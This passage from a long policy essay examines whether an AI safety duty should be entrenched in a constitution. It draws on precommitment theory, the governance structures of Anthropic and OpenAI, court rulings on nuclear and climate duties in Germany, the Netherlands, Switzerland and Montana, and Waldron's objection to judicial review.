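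In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster himself came to stress a flaw in the comparison. Ulysses bound himself, but people who write constitutions mostly bind others, such as a lawmaker elected in 2040 who never agreed to the limits.

Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, offered a different defence in "Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy" (1988). He argued that constraints can create abilities as well as remove them, much as the rules of grammar make it possible to say things. Laws protecting elections and free speech limit what a majority can do, but without them nobody could tell what the majority wanted. This argument fits an AI safety duty aimed at disasters that would end self-government, such as the deaths of much of the population or an AI-assisted seizure of power. It does not extend to a duty to avoid, say, $1 billion in property damage, which is ordinary regulation that a later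 majority should be free to change. Holmes's argument therefore supports a much narrower duty than one based on the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

Another reason to entrench the duty is that many of the people at risk can't vote because they are children or not yet born. A separate provision in the Greek revision would require the state to consider justice between generations when it plans policy. It received the same 161 votes as the AI clause.

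But future people would also gain from AI, perhaps enormously, and a rule that delayed new medicines by ten years would hurt some of them, so caution does not always benefit them. The best argument for caution is still that delayed benefits usually arrive eventually, while human extinction would leave no one to receive them. This justifies special protection against irreversible harm but gives little reason to extend it to harms that people can repair.

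Supporters also hope that entrenchment would resist lobbying. AI companies have far more money at stake in a safety rule than any one voter does, so they can afford to keep lobbying until a legislature repeals it. They would have to win several votes, possibly years apart, to remove an entrenched duty. But entrenchment protects any text that is adopted, including one that lobbyists helped to write. Companies can also lobby to cut the budget of the regulator that enforces the duty, which in most countries takes only an ordinary vote.

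### The dead hand

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. "The earth belongs in usufruct to the living", he wrote to James Madison in September 1789. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that a constitution should expire after about 19 years, because the people who had agreed to it would no longer be a majority.

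Madison replied the following February that the living also inherit benefits from the dead and may fairly owe something in return. He thought that a constitution with an expiry date would lose people's respect and invite a struggle every time it ran out. He also argued that people tacitly accept a law if they could repeal it but choose not to. This last argument works for ordinary statutes but not for entrenched ones. If 55% of a country wants to repeal a safety duty and the constitution requires two-thirds, the duty survives without the majority's consent.

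Supporters of a safety duty have a better reply in Jefferson's own principle of usufruct, the right to use property without damaging it. His letter was largely about whether one generation could leave its debts to another. People who release a model that causes an irreversible catastrophe bind their successors far more than any constitution could. By his reasoning, the living may change the rules on AI as often as they like, but they may not ruin the world for later generations.

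### Precommitment when people disagree

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who also objects to judges having the last word on legislation, criticizes the comparison with Ulysses in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knew that the song would derange him, but legislators who later want to relax a safety rule may be sane and have reached a different view. Waldron imagines a woman torn between religious beliefs who settles on one and asks a friend to lock away her theology books. Later her doubts return and she asks for the books back. If the friend refuses, he is siding with one of her considered opinions against another, not protecting her from madness.

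This objection is strong because informed people disagree today about the size of the risk from AI. If one camp happened to win a supermajority in 2027, entrenchment would keep its rule in force even after most people had been persuaded that it was wrong.

The strongest reply to Waldron is that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree in advance that a commercial deadline is a bad reason to skip a test. A duty to have safety cases independently reviewed guards against the temptation to do so, without deciding how much risk is too much. Waldron could answer that some people reasonably think compulsory review isn't worth the burden. A procedural duty is easier to defend against him than a numerical limit, but his objection still partly applies. The Greek system helps somewhat because two parliaments must agree, with an election in between, so a brief burst of enthusiasm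 is less likely to bind everyone for decades.

### Keeping the rule up to date

An entrenched rule can also go out of date. Suppose a constitution had copied the computing threshold in the three state laws. If developers then learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the duty would not cover those models. A legislature could correct an ordinary statute within months, but Greece allows no constitutional revision within five years of the last one, and the next would again need two parliaments.

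The usual solution is for the constitution to require the state to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe very low, and for a statute to set the thresholds and tests. Greek data protection works roughly this way, since Article 9A of the constitution guarantees the right and a statute supplies the details.

But a legislature could then make the duty meaningless by setting a weak standard, for example by accepting a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. A court would probably have to decide how weak a standard could be before it breached the constitution, so leaving standards to elected politicians may still give judges the most important question. A drafter could reduce this problem by requiring the legislature to state the level of risk it accepts and to vote on it again every few years. A judge can easily check whether that vote took place, and voters can see who supported that level of risk.

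Expiry dates are another option, and constitutions have used them. The US constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any amendment to that clause until then. Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. India's constitution reserved seats in its legislatures for disadvantaged castes and tribes for ten years from 1950, but parliament has extended the reservations every time they were due to end. An expiry date may therefore lead to a real reconsideration or a routine renewal.

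An AI safety duty that lapsed after five to ten years would outlast one or two elections. It would also meet Jefferson's objection to binding later generations and limit how long outdated rules stayed in force. But companies would know in advance when the duty was due to lapse and could concentrate their lobbying on that year.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company's founders may have the same worry as people drafting a constitution, except that they expect the pressure to come from investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to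 the public, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of financially disinterested trustees meant to keep that balance.

The trust could at first elect one of the board's five directors and was due to elect a majority later (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It now elects four of seven (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, so they can choose the other three directors whatever the public shareholders want.

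According to the registration statement, the share held by Anthropic's trust has no vote on general shareholder matters, so the trust's main power is electing and removing directors. If the trustees thought a safety case was inadequate, they could press their directors to refuse the release and replace any who wouldn't. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust's power more strongly, reporting that it can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post describing the company's charter shortly before it went public, reports that the charter also entitled the trust to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

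The trust lacked that majority in early October, when one of its four seats was empty. That left three directors on each side, and the charter let the chief executive break ties. Zinner adds that one of the four seats requires an additional approval. The trustees' expertise is also a concern. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that they are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board does have a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, identifies its two members as the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

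The trustees choose their own successors. Under the charter that loops describes, nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. This strongly entrenches the trust, but the trust agreement is a separate document that Anthropic had not published by early October. An earlier forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If so, the trust protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors but not from the people who run the company.

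The balance should shift over time because the founders' share ends once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire.

Very few people could enforce any of this in court. According to three lawyers quoted in the forum post, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Delaware law also lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over how its directors balance profit and purpose, if they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price on 20 November, $2 million bought about 22,500 Anthropic shares.

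But a court hearing such a suit would rarely decide whether the safety case was adequate, because directors aren't liable if their decision was informed, disinterested and one that a sensible person could have made. Only shareholders, not the wider public, can sue on this ground, and shareholders usually gain from a release.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee can reject a safety case itself, while Anthropic's trustees have to work through directors. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

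The committee is easier to change than Anthropic's trust appears to be, since it belongs to a nonprofit board that picks its own members. The main outside check comes from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. OpenAI made commitments to both about the committee's powers in return for their not opposing the restructuring, and agreed to notify them before significant changes. Either could go to court if OpenAI broke those commitments, but ordinary citizens generally could not. Voters elect both officials, so this private arrangement has a link to democracy that Anthropic's lacks. Neither attorney general has agreed to judge whether a particular model is safe.

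OpenAI's history also shows that a formal power may have little effect. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but nobody needed a court to reverse the decision. A committee that halted a valuable model would face similar pressure.

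## How courts have enforced constitutional duties to prevent harm

There is no case law on AI safety clauses like the one Greece is considering, but judges have applied equally general duties to nuclear power and climate change. Their rulings give some idea of how they would apply an AI safety clause.

### Residual risk in the Kalkar case

In December 1972, German authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. Fast breeders run on plutonium and can produce more fuel than they use. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued to overturn the permit. An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete rules for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to Germany's constitutional court.

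The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act, finding this wording compatible with the separation of powers and with the principle that parliament must itself take the most important decisions affecting basic rights. The court held that parliament had to decide whether to allow nuclear power at all, which it had done by passing the Act, but did not have to define the acceptable risks of each type of reactor.

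Some "residual risk" would remain, because nobody can rule out an accident. Parliament had accepted this in principle, and the court left it to the executive to judge how much of that risk was tolerable at a particular plant. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the standard was stricter when the possible harm was worse. The judges refused to predict whether breeder reactors would prove useful or harmful, because they had no legal criteria for doing so.

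The court also defended the Act's vague wording. It reasoned that rigid safety rules could fall behind the science, while a reference to "existing scientific knowledge" would become stricter as knowledge improved. The court admitted that agencies, and judges if someone sues, would have to work out what the words require. A law requiring an "adequate" AI safety case would likewise leave them to decide what counts as adequate.

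Politicians later stopped the reactor that the judges had declined to stop. Marth recounts in *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder in the Ups and Downs* that the builders finished it in 1985 but never got permission to start it, because the party governing the state wanted to abandon nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the national parliament sped up the closure of Germany's other reactors. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) held that parliament could do this without new findings about danger, although the law unreasonably stopped two power companies from using electricity allowances they had been promised. A legislature can change its mind about a risk even if the evidence has not changed, but it may owe something to companies that relied on the old rules.

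### Borrowed numbers in the Netherlands and Germany

The Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, asked judges to go much further than the Kalkar court had and order the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Dutch courts cannot test statutes against the national constitution, but the constitution requires them to apply human rights treaties. Urgenda relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It won in 2015, again on appeal in 2018, and finally in the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019).

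The Supreme Court's reasoning for the 25% figure began with the convention, which requires a state to take suitable measures against a real and immediate risk to life, even if the harm may be decades away. Politicians normally decide how much one country should contribute to solving a global problem, but the court held that judges could identify a minimum contribution in "clear-cut cases", where scientists and governments largely agreed on one.

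The court's evidence for that agreement was a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate change. The report contained a scenario in which developed countries cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020, and governments had endorsed this range at a series of climate conferences. The Dutch government had aimed for 30% until 2011, when it switched to a European target of 20%. It never explained why 20% was still safe, so the court held it to 25%, the bottom of the range.

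The most doubtful step was applying the range to one country, because the IPCC had proposed it for developed countries as a group. The court answered that the government had given no reason why the Netherlands, with its high emissions per person, should do less than the group. Scientific uncertainty also counted against the government, because dangerous warming might begin below the agreed temperature limits, and the court thought this called for larger cuts. The government lost partly because of the science and partly because it could not justify its change of policy.

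The Netherlands met the target in 2020, but its emissions rose above that level as Covid-19 lockdowns ended, according to *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. International IDEA also lists measures that the government linked to the litigation, including closing one coal plant about four years early and doubling a green energy subsidy to €4 billion. The pandemic makes it hard to tell how much of the 2020 reduction the courts caused.

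Article 20a of the German constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for the sake of future generations. A 2019 climate law set a target of cutting emissions by 55% by 2030 but set none for later years. A group including the young activist Luisa Neubauer complained to the constitutional court that the law was too weak.

In 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected most of the arguments in a challenge to the Federal Climate Change Act. *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the court's summary of the ruling, explains that the judges found no breach of the state's duty to protect life and health or of Article 20a of the constitution. They did rule that the law threatened the complainants' future freedom, because Germany would have so little of its carbon allowance left after 2030 that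 the state might have to restrict almost everything people do. The court ordered parliament to specify by the end of 2022 how emissions reductions would continue after 2030.

The judges also borrowed their standard. They used the Paris Agreement goal that parliament had written into law, which was to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. In its full order, the Federal Constitutional Court (2021) wrote that courts should not, in principle, turn the open wording of Article 20a into numerical limits. Parliament could change the goal if it did so openly, so that the public could debate the change. Until then, the court would hold parliament to the goal it had chosen.

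To turn a temperature goal into a limit on Germany's emissions, someone has to estimate how much carbon dioxide the world can still release and then decide Germany's share. A German expert council had estimated this share at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards, for a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The emissions allowed under the 2019 law would have used up most of that by 2030. The court found the council's method sound, but considered both steps too uncertain for the result to serve as an exact limit. It still required parliament to take the estimate into account, along with any sufficiently reliable sign of irreversible harm.

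Parliament responded within three months and did more than the court had asked. It raised the 2030 target to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and brought forward climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045, according to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*. It later weakened the law by dropping separate targets for each sector of the economy. More than 54,000 people joined a new complaint, which was still pending in February 2026, according to the Forum Recht Foundation's *Five Years Since the Climate Resolution* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* (2026) reports that some of the 2021 claimants filed another complaint on 30 November, against three laws.

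In January 2026 the Federal Administrative Court, which is not a constitutional court, also enforced the statute's numerical targets. It ordered the government to strengthen its climate programme so that Germany would meet them. The constitutional ruling had pushed parliament to write more precise duties, which later judges could enforce more easily.

### Switzerland's missing limit and Montana's ban

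KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, argued that their government was failing to protect them from heatwaves, which are especially dangerous at their age. Swiss authorities and courts dismissed the claim without examining it properly. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had breached the right to private and family life (press release reproduced in Backer 2024, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*). It also found that Switzerland had denied the association access to a court.

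The European court accepted the IPCC's findings but did not choose an emissions limit. It required states to set their own, with a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality, interim targets and regular updates. It gave them little freedom over whether to set these limits but a great deal over how to meet them. Switzerland had not set a national carbon budget or any equivalent limit, and it had missed its own target for 2020.

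Four individual women had also sued, but the court let only the association proceed because the women had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. The German court had done the reverse in 2021, hearing individuals and turning away two environmental associations. If the people drafting an AI duty leave judges to decide who can sue, courts may refuse to hear individuals or campaign groups.

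In June 2024 both houses of the Swiss parliament responded to the ruling with declarations that accused the European court of judicial activism and said Switzerland was already doing enough. The government agreed in August that the country met the ruling's requirements, pointing partly to new climate legislation. A committee of the governments of the court's member states supervises compliance. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* reports that the committee found the implementation insufficient and asked for another report in 2026. The committee can keep up political pressure on Switzerland but has no power to write its carbon budget.

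Montana's constitution is unusually explicit in giving residents a right to a "clean and healthful environment" and requiring the state to maintain and improve it. Sixteen young people challenged a law that restricted state agencies from considering greenhouse gases or climate effects when reviewing projects such as power plants. In *Held v. Montana*, the Montana Supreme Court (2024) ruled that the right included a stable climate. It upheld a lower court's decision striking down that restriction and a related law that limited the remedies courts could grant.

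University College Cork's *Held v Montana* explains that the state argued that the restriction did not cause the young people's injuries and that removing it would not remedy them. The state did not seriously dispute the evidence about climate change, so the judges did not have to resolve a scientific disagreement. Their ruling prevented the legislature from barring officials from considering climate change, but it did not require Montana to cut emissions or refuse any permit.

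The legislature responded in 2025 by letting agencies assess some emissions but barring them from using the assessment as a reason to refuse a permit. Shanahan, Dillon and Poteat note in *A Changing Regulatory Climate in Montana* that agencies had not yet received formal guidance on how to apply the ruling. A legislature can thus comply with an order to consider a risk while ensuring that the assessment has very little effect on permit decisions.

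### Where the figures came from

| Ruling | Figure the court enforced | Source of the figure | What the court left to others | Approximate time to final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalkar | None | None | How much residual risk to accept | Almost 6 years from the permit |
| Urgenda | 25% cut by 2020 | IPCC range that governments had endorsed | How to make the cut | 6 years from the lawsuit |
| Neubauer | Warming well below 2°C | Paris Agreement, through a German statute | Emissions targets after 2030 | Over 2 years from the first complaint |
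| KlimaSeniorinnen | None, but Switzerland had to set one | None | The limit and the measures to meet it | Over 7 years from the first request |
| Held | None | None | Whether to grant permits | Almost 5 years from the lawsuit |

None of these courts calculated an acceptable level of risk itself. Only the Dutch courts imposed an emissions figure that the government was resisting, and they took it from a body whose work the government had already accepted. A court that uses an outside figure must still judge which source to rely on and whether the figure fits the case, but it can point to something other than its own opinion.

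### Objections from governments and dissenting judges

The Dutch government argued that elected politicians, not courts, should decide on emissions cuts. The Supreme Court accepted that these decisions belong to government and parliament but said both must stay within the law, including human rights treaties. It added that its order left the state free to choose the measures, and that a court could not order parliament to pass a law with particular content.

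That answer is only partly convincing. Urgenda's order let the government choose how to cut emissions, such as by closing coal plants or taxing fuel. But the size and speed of the cut were also political questions, because they determined how much the public would have to pay and how soon.

Tim Eicke, the British judge who cast the only vote against the main ruling in KlimaSeniorinnen, thought his colleagues had created a right that the convention did not contain. He also feared the ruling might lead governments to spend their time defending climate measures in court instead of adopting them. Swiss critics added that voters had rejected a stricter climate law in a 2021 referendum, so the judges were faulting a policy that the public had helped to choose directly. Swiss voters did approve a law with a net-zero target two years later, which weakens the idea that the court was simply overruling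 them.

The majority of judges replied that courts cannot replace action by legislatures and governments, but that democracy is more than majority rule. In their view, judges complement elections by making sure governments respect the rights they have promised to protect. Switzerland's reaction suggests that Eicke was right to doubt how much the ruling would achieve, but it doesn't show that he was right about the law.

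*Montana Supreme Court sides with youth plaintiffs in landmark climate lawsuit* (Eggert) reports that the governor and Republican lawmakers said the justices had overstepped their authority. Justice Jim Rice dissented, arguing that the young plaintiffs lacked standing to sue because their injury was no different from the general public's. Chief Justice Mike McGrath wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs had a sufficient personal stake, and he rejected the argument that climate policy was a matter for the other branches alone. Anyone who sued over an AI catastrophe that had not yet happened would face Rice's objection.

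The German court gave the fullest defence of judicial involvement. It reasoned that politicians work to the timetable of the next election, and that future generations, who will suffer most from climate change, have no voice in today's politics. Article 20a exists partly to counter this, and it could not do so if parliament alone decided what the article meant. This reasoning explains why courts should have some role, but not where that role should end. Lawyers from both sides of the 2021 case agreed at a public discussion in 2026 that courts cannot replace political majorities.

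### How far the comparison with AI holds

The climate judges relied on a degree of agreement that does not exist for AI. The Dutch government accepted that climate change was dangerous and argued mainly about how fast to act. In a dispute over a safety case, the developer would deny that its model was dangerous, and experts might not agree on how to test whether it was. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case declined to quantify their doubts. AI has no counterpart to the IPCC's emissions range, so a court looking for a numerical limit might find only the developer's own threshold. If lawmakers want judges to enforce such a limit on AI risk, they will have to write one into law or appoint a body to set it.

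Emissions also accumulate slowly, and a country that misses a target can make up some of the difference later. A single AI model might cause no serious harm, or it might cause a disaster, and once its developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall every copy. The climate cases took between two and seven years, while a company may want to release a model within weeks. Even a ruling a year later might concern a model the company had already replaced.

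The courts' usual answer to the democratic objection, that the government remains free to choose how to comply, also works less well for AI. A government ordered to cut emissions can choose among many measures. If a court rules that the risk from one finished model is too high, the developer may be able to add safeguards, but otherwise it can comply only by not releasing the model. The judge would then come much closer to deciding for herself whether the safety case is adequate.

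Kalkar resembles an AI dispute more closely because it concerned one installation and the risk of a rare but terrible accident, whose probability experts could not settle by experiment. The court left parliament to decide whether to permit the technology and to set the standard, and the executive to apply that standard to each plant. This division would be sensible for frontier models, but it requires an executive agency that examines them. In California, the developer judges its own precautions, so a court that followed the same approach would be deferring to the company.

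Courts could apply other parts of these rulings without scientific consensus. If a regulator relaxed its limit on acceptable risk from one in ten million to one in a million, a court could ask for its reasons, as the Dutch judges did when their government lowered its climate target. The regulator might have good reasons, such as better safeguards, but it would have to state them. Courts could also require a legislature to revisit its AI rules as knowledge improved, since the German judges recognised a similar duty for nuclear power and climate change.

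The lesson of Held may be even easier to apply. If a legislature banned its AI regulator from considering catastrophic risks, a court could strike down the ban under a constitutional safety duty without deciding how large those risks were. But Montana's experience suggests that the ruling would achieve little unless the regulator could also act on what it found.

None of these rulings placed a duty directly on a private company, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice declined to do so in March 2026, when it dismissed an environmental group's attempt to ban the manufacture of cars with combustion engines. Morgan Lewis' *German Federal Court of Justice Sets Limits on Private-Law Climate Lawsuits* (2026) explains that neither the Paris Agreement nor Germany's climate law gives individual companies a carbon budget, and that courts cannot impose far-reaching climate measures on companies without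 an explicit legal basis. By the same reasoning, a citizen who wanted to stop a particular AI release would need a statute specifying what developers must prove and to whom.

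## The democratic objection to giving judges the last word

The Dutch government argued in the Urgenda case that elected politicians, not judges, should decide how fast to cut emissions. American lawyers have debated the same objection for decades, mostly over segregation, labour law and abortion. In 1962 Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor, called it the "counter-majoritarian difficulty". A court that strikes down a statute overrides the representatives of people alive today. Bickel called this practice "a deviant institution in the American democracy" but still defended it.

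In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that a country whose democracy works reasonably well should not let judges override its legislature on questions of rights. He objects to strong-form review, in which the legislature cannot set aside the court's ruling by an ordinary vote. He accepts that courts should make officials obey the law, and he respects the case for letting judges warn a legislature that a statute threatens someone's rights.

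### Four assumptions

Waldron's argument applies only to a society that meets four conditions. Its elected legislature works reasonably well, and so do its independent courts. Most of its citizens and officials care about individual and minority rights, but they disagree in good faith about what those rights are.

Two people can both value free speech and still disagree about whether to ban racist abuse. A bill of rights won't settle the matter, because its drafters usually chose vague words to cover up such disagreements. Someone has to settle it, using a method that doesn't reopen the disagreement. A rule that parliament's decision stands unless it violates rights can't do this, because people disagree about whether the decision violates rights.

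A rule that an AI law stands unless it permits unreasonable risk would fail in the same way. Waldron's argument applies to disagreements about AI as well as those about abortion, even though disagreements about AI are partly about facts. He allows that questions about rights may have correct answers too, but argues that nobody can demonstrate the answer so clearly that the other side would be unreasonable to deny it. The same is true of a 0.1% estimate of catastrophe made before a model's release.

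He then divides the reasons for choosing a decision-maker into those about outcomes (who is more likely to decide correctly) and those about process (who has a right to take part). For example, a stranger on a bus might judge better than a mother whether her child deserves punishment, but the decision is still hers.

### Whether judges decide better

Defenders of judicial review commonly claim that courts see how a law affects real people, work from the text of a bill of rights, and have to give reasons. Waldron disputes all of this. He writes that by the time a case reaches the highest court, it is mostly no longer about the individuals involved, whom campaign groups often picked to suit an abstract argument. The text distracts judges, who argue about how to read old phrases. As for reasons, the US Supreme Court's fifty-page opinion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) has only a few paragraphs on the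 moral questions about abortion. British MPs' debate on an abortion bill in 1966 fills about a hundred pages of the parliamentary record, and even the bill's opponents praised the way the House had listened to them.

He chose one of Parliament's better days, so the comparison makes legislatures look better than they usually are. But the worry about text also applies to AI. Judges applying the proposed Greek clause could spend years deciding whether "so that" creates an obligation, without discussing whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon.

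The claim about real cases is more convincing for AI than for abortion, because the test results in a system's safety case would still matter on appeal. But a court would see those results only when it reviewed a decision about that system. A court asked to strike down a whole AI statute might have no safety case in front of it.

Courts have also tended to defer to governments in emergencies, when people most need protection from a frightened majority. Waldron cites *Korematsu* (1944), in which the US Supreme Court refused to protect citizens of Japanese descent from wartime internment. If a government wanted to waive an entrenched AI safety duty to keep up with a rival country, it would tell the court that national security was at stake, and many judges would probably defer.

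Waldron concludes that the arguments about outcomes don't clearly favour either courts or legislatures. Hutchinson (2009) goes further and doubts that anyone can reliably tell which decisions about rights are correct. If he is right, claims about better outcomes depend on claims about fair process. His scepticism seems too strong for AI risk, which is partly a matter of fact. But there is no record of correct and incorrect decisions on AI safety cases with which to compare the two institutions.

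### Equal votes

Waldron argues that if neither courts nor legislatures are clearly better at deciding, the choice between them should depend on fairness. He imagines a citizen on the losing side who asks why these people made the decision, and why those who agreed with her did not count for more. Defenders of a legislature can answer that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing its members, and that the members decided by majority, which gives each opinion as much weight as possible while counting them all equally.

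Defenders of a court have a weaker answer than defenders of a legislature for a citizen who disagrees with its decision. Elected politicians may have appointed the judges, but judges don't answer to voters as legislators do. Judges also settle their own disagreements by majority vote, five to four if necessary, although they represent nobody and have no personal claim to an equal say. Waldron regards final review by judges as "a rather insulting form of disenfranchisement" when his four assumptions hold.

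Suppose a voter would accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an AI disaster in return for faster medical research. If parliament sets the limit at one in ten million, she has lost a vote and can campaign to change the result. But if nine judges decide that the word "safe" in the constitution requires that limit, she needs a supermajority to amend the constitution or new judges to reinterpret it.

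Bellamy's *Political Constitutionalism* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion from the republican tradition in philosophy, which objects to anyone being subject to another person's unchecked power. Bellamy sees judges whom nobody can vote out as arbitrary rulers, and thinks that competitive elections and majority rule protect rights well enough. He also argues that judicial review favours privileged minorities over unprivileged ones. In AI policy, the privileged minority would be the developers, who would have the best lawyers and could ask courts to strike down safety laws. Hickey, replying to Bellamy from within the republican tradition, bases a case for judicial review on the fact that people disagree about rights.

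*In Defense of Judicial Review* argues more generally that even if judicial review makes the process less fair, its opponents must also show that better decisions would not make up for this. This reply is especially relevant to AI because one wrong decision could be catastrophic. But high stakes are a reason to choose whoever makes fewer serious mistakes, and that could be the legislature.

### Which AI disputes the objection reaches

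In most disputes over safety cases, a court would review a regulator's decision or a company's compliance, not a statute. Waldron does not object to this, since a judge who makes an official follow a statute is carrying out the legislature's decision.

His objection becomes relevant again if the duty is so vague that judges have to decide what it requires. Suppose a constitution requires the state to keep the risk from AI "very low". A judge who takes this to mean one in ten million a year imposes a limit 1,000 times stricter than that of a colleague who takes it to mean one in 10,000. Although both are officially only reviewing a regulator, each has in practice made the value judgement that Germany's constitutional court declined to make about nuclear reactors.

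| What the court does | Whom it overrules | Can an ordinary majority change the rule? | Force of Waldron's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes down a law exempting military models from an entrenched safety duty | The legislature | No | Full |
| Decides how low "very low" is in an entrenched duty | A regulator, but legislators must follow the ruling too | No | Nearly full |
| Decides what "unreasonable risk" means in a statute | A regulator or company | Yes | Moderate |
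| Finds that a regulator ignored evidence that a statute told it to consider | A regulator | Yes | Slight |

Waldron acknowledged this difficulty in a footnote. Several colleagues had urged him to consider whether his argument also applied to courts that review officials' actions under statutes that are very old or need a lot of interpretation. He replied that extending it this way might either reduce the argument to absurdity or be an attractive application of it, and he left the question open.

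New York's abandoned ban on unreasonable risk belongs in the third row, because legislators could have replaced the judges' standard with a numerical one at their next session. The same words in a constitution would belong in the second row. Anyone who wants to entrench an AI safety duty and also takes Waldron seriously should therefore word the duty precisely or leave the standard to a statute.

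### The conditions of democracy

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who defended judicial review, denied that a majority vote always deserves respect. Waldron illustrates Dworkin's view with terrorists voting on a captive's fate, where the captive would have no reason to accept the result even if he had a vote. On this view, majority rule has authority only among people who treat each other with equal concern and respect, so a court doesn't harm democracy when it correctly strikes down a law that violates that condition. Dworkin accepted that a mistaken court damages democracy, but no more than a legislature that makes the same mistake.

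Waldron answers that people can take one another's rights seriously and still get some of them wrong. No society would qualify as a democracy if its citizens had to be correct about every right. He adds that a fair procedure matters even when the decision is about democracy itself. If only men could vote on who should have the vote, women could fairly complain about the procedure whatever the result.

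Dworkin's argument covers some AI laws. A statute would threaten elections if it let the government use AI to spy on opposition parties, or if it exempted a model that could help a small group seize power. But the argument fits ordinary safety disputes poorly. Legislators who accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe expose themselves and their families to it along with everyone else, so although they may be reckless, they are not treating anyone as an inferior.

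His proviso is also hard to apply. A court that blocks a release has improved democracy only if it was right about the danger, and people may never find out whether it was if the model never reaches the public.

### People without a vote

In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), John Hart Ely argued that judges should leave most choices about values to legislatures, but intervene if the people in power were shutting out their opponents or a majority persistently ignored some minority. His theory grew out of a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court case, *Carolene Products*, which mentioned "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities". Waldron accepts that judicial review has some plausibility for such groups if the judges are less prejudiced than the legislators. He explains that a group is insular if it shares too few interests with other people to form alliances.

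People who do not use AI bear some of its risks without getting all of its benefits. But most of them can vote, and they are neither isolated nor hated. Like users, they want safe hospitals and secure jobs, so they can find allies. They may still lose to better-organised companies, but so do taxpayers and bus passengers, and Ely did not propose that judges protect every large, loosely organised group.

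Foreigners have a better claim to judicial protection, because a model released in California could harm people in Kenya, who can't vote in Sacramento or Washington. The US Supreme Court described non-citizens living in the country as a discrete and insular minority in *Graham v. Richardson* (1971). People living abroad are further from Ely's concern, because they don't belong to the community whose politics he wanted to repair, and their own governments can bargain for them. Most of the disasters people fear from AI would also hurt the country that allowed them, so its voters have selfish reasons to prevent them. This also protects foreigners, but the protection would disappear if the harm fell mainly abroad, for instance if a legislature waived safety checks for models sold only to foreign armies.

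Future people are shut out of politics most completely, as Germany's constitutional court noted in its climate ruling. Yet they are hardly a despised minority, because they include the voters' grandchildren. Waldron points out that judges protect an unpopular group better than legislators only if the group's sympathisers are mostly among the elite, because independent judges can then act on their sympathy without fearing the voters. There is little reason to assume that judges care more than voters do about people who will be alive in 2100.

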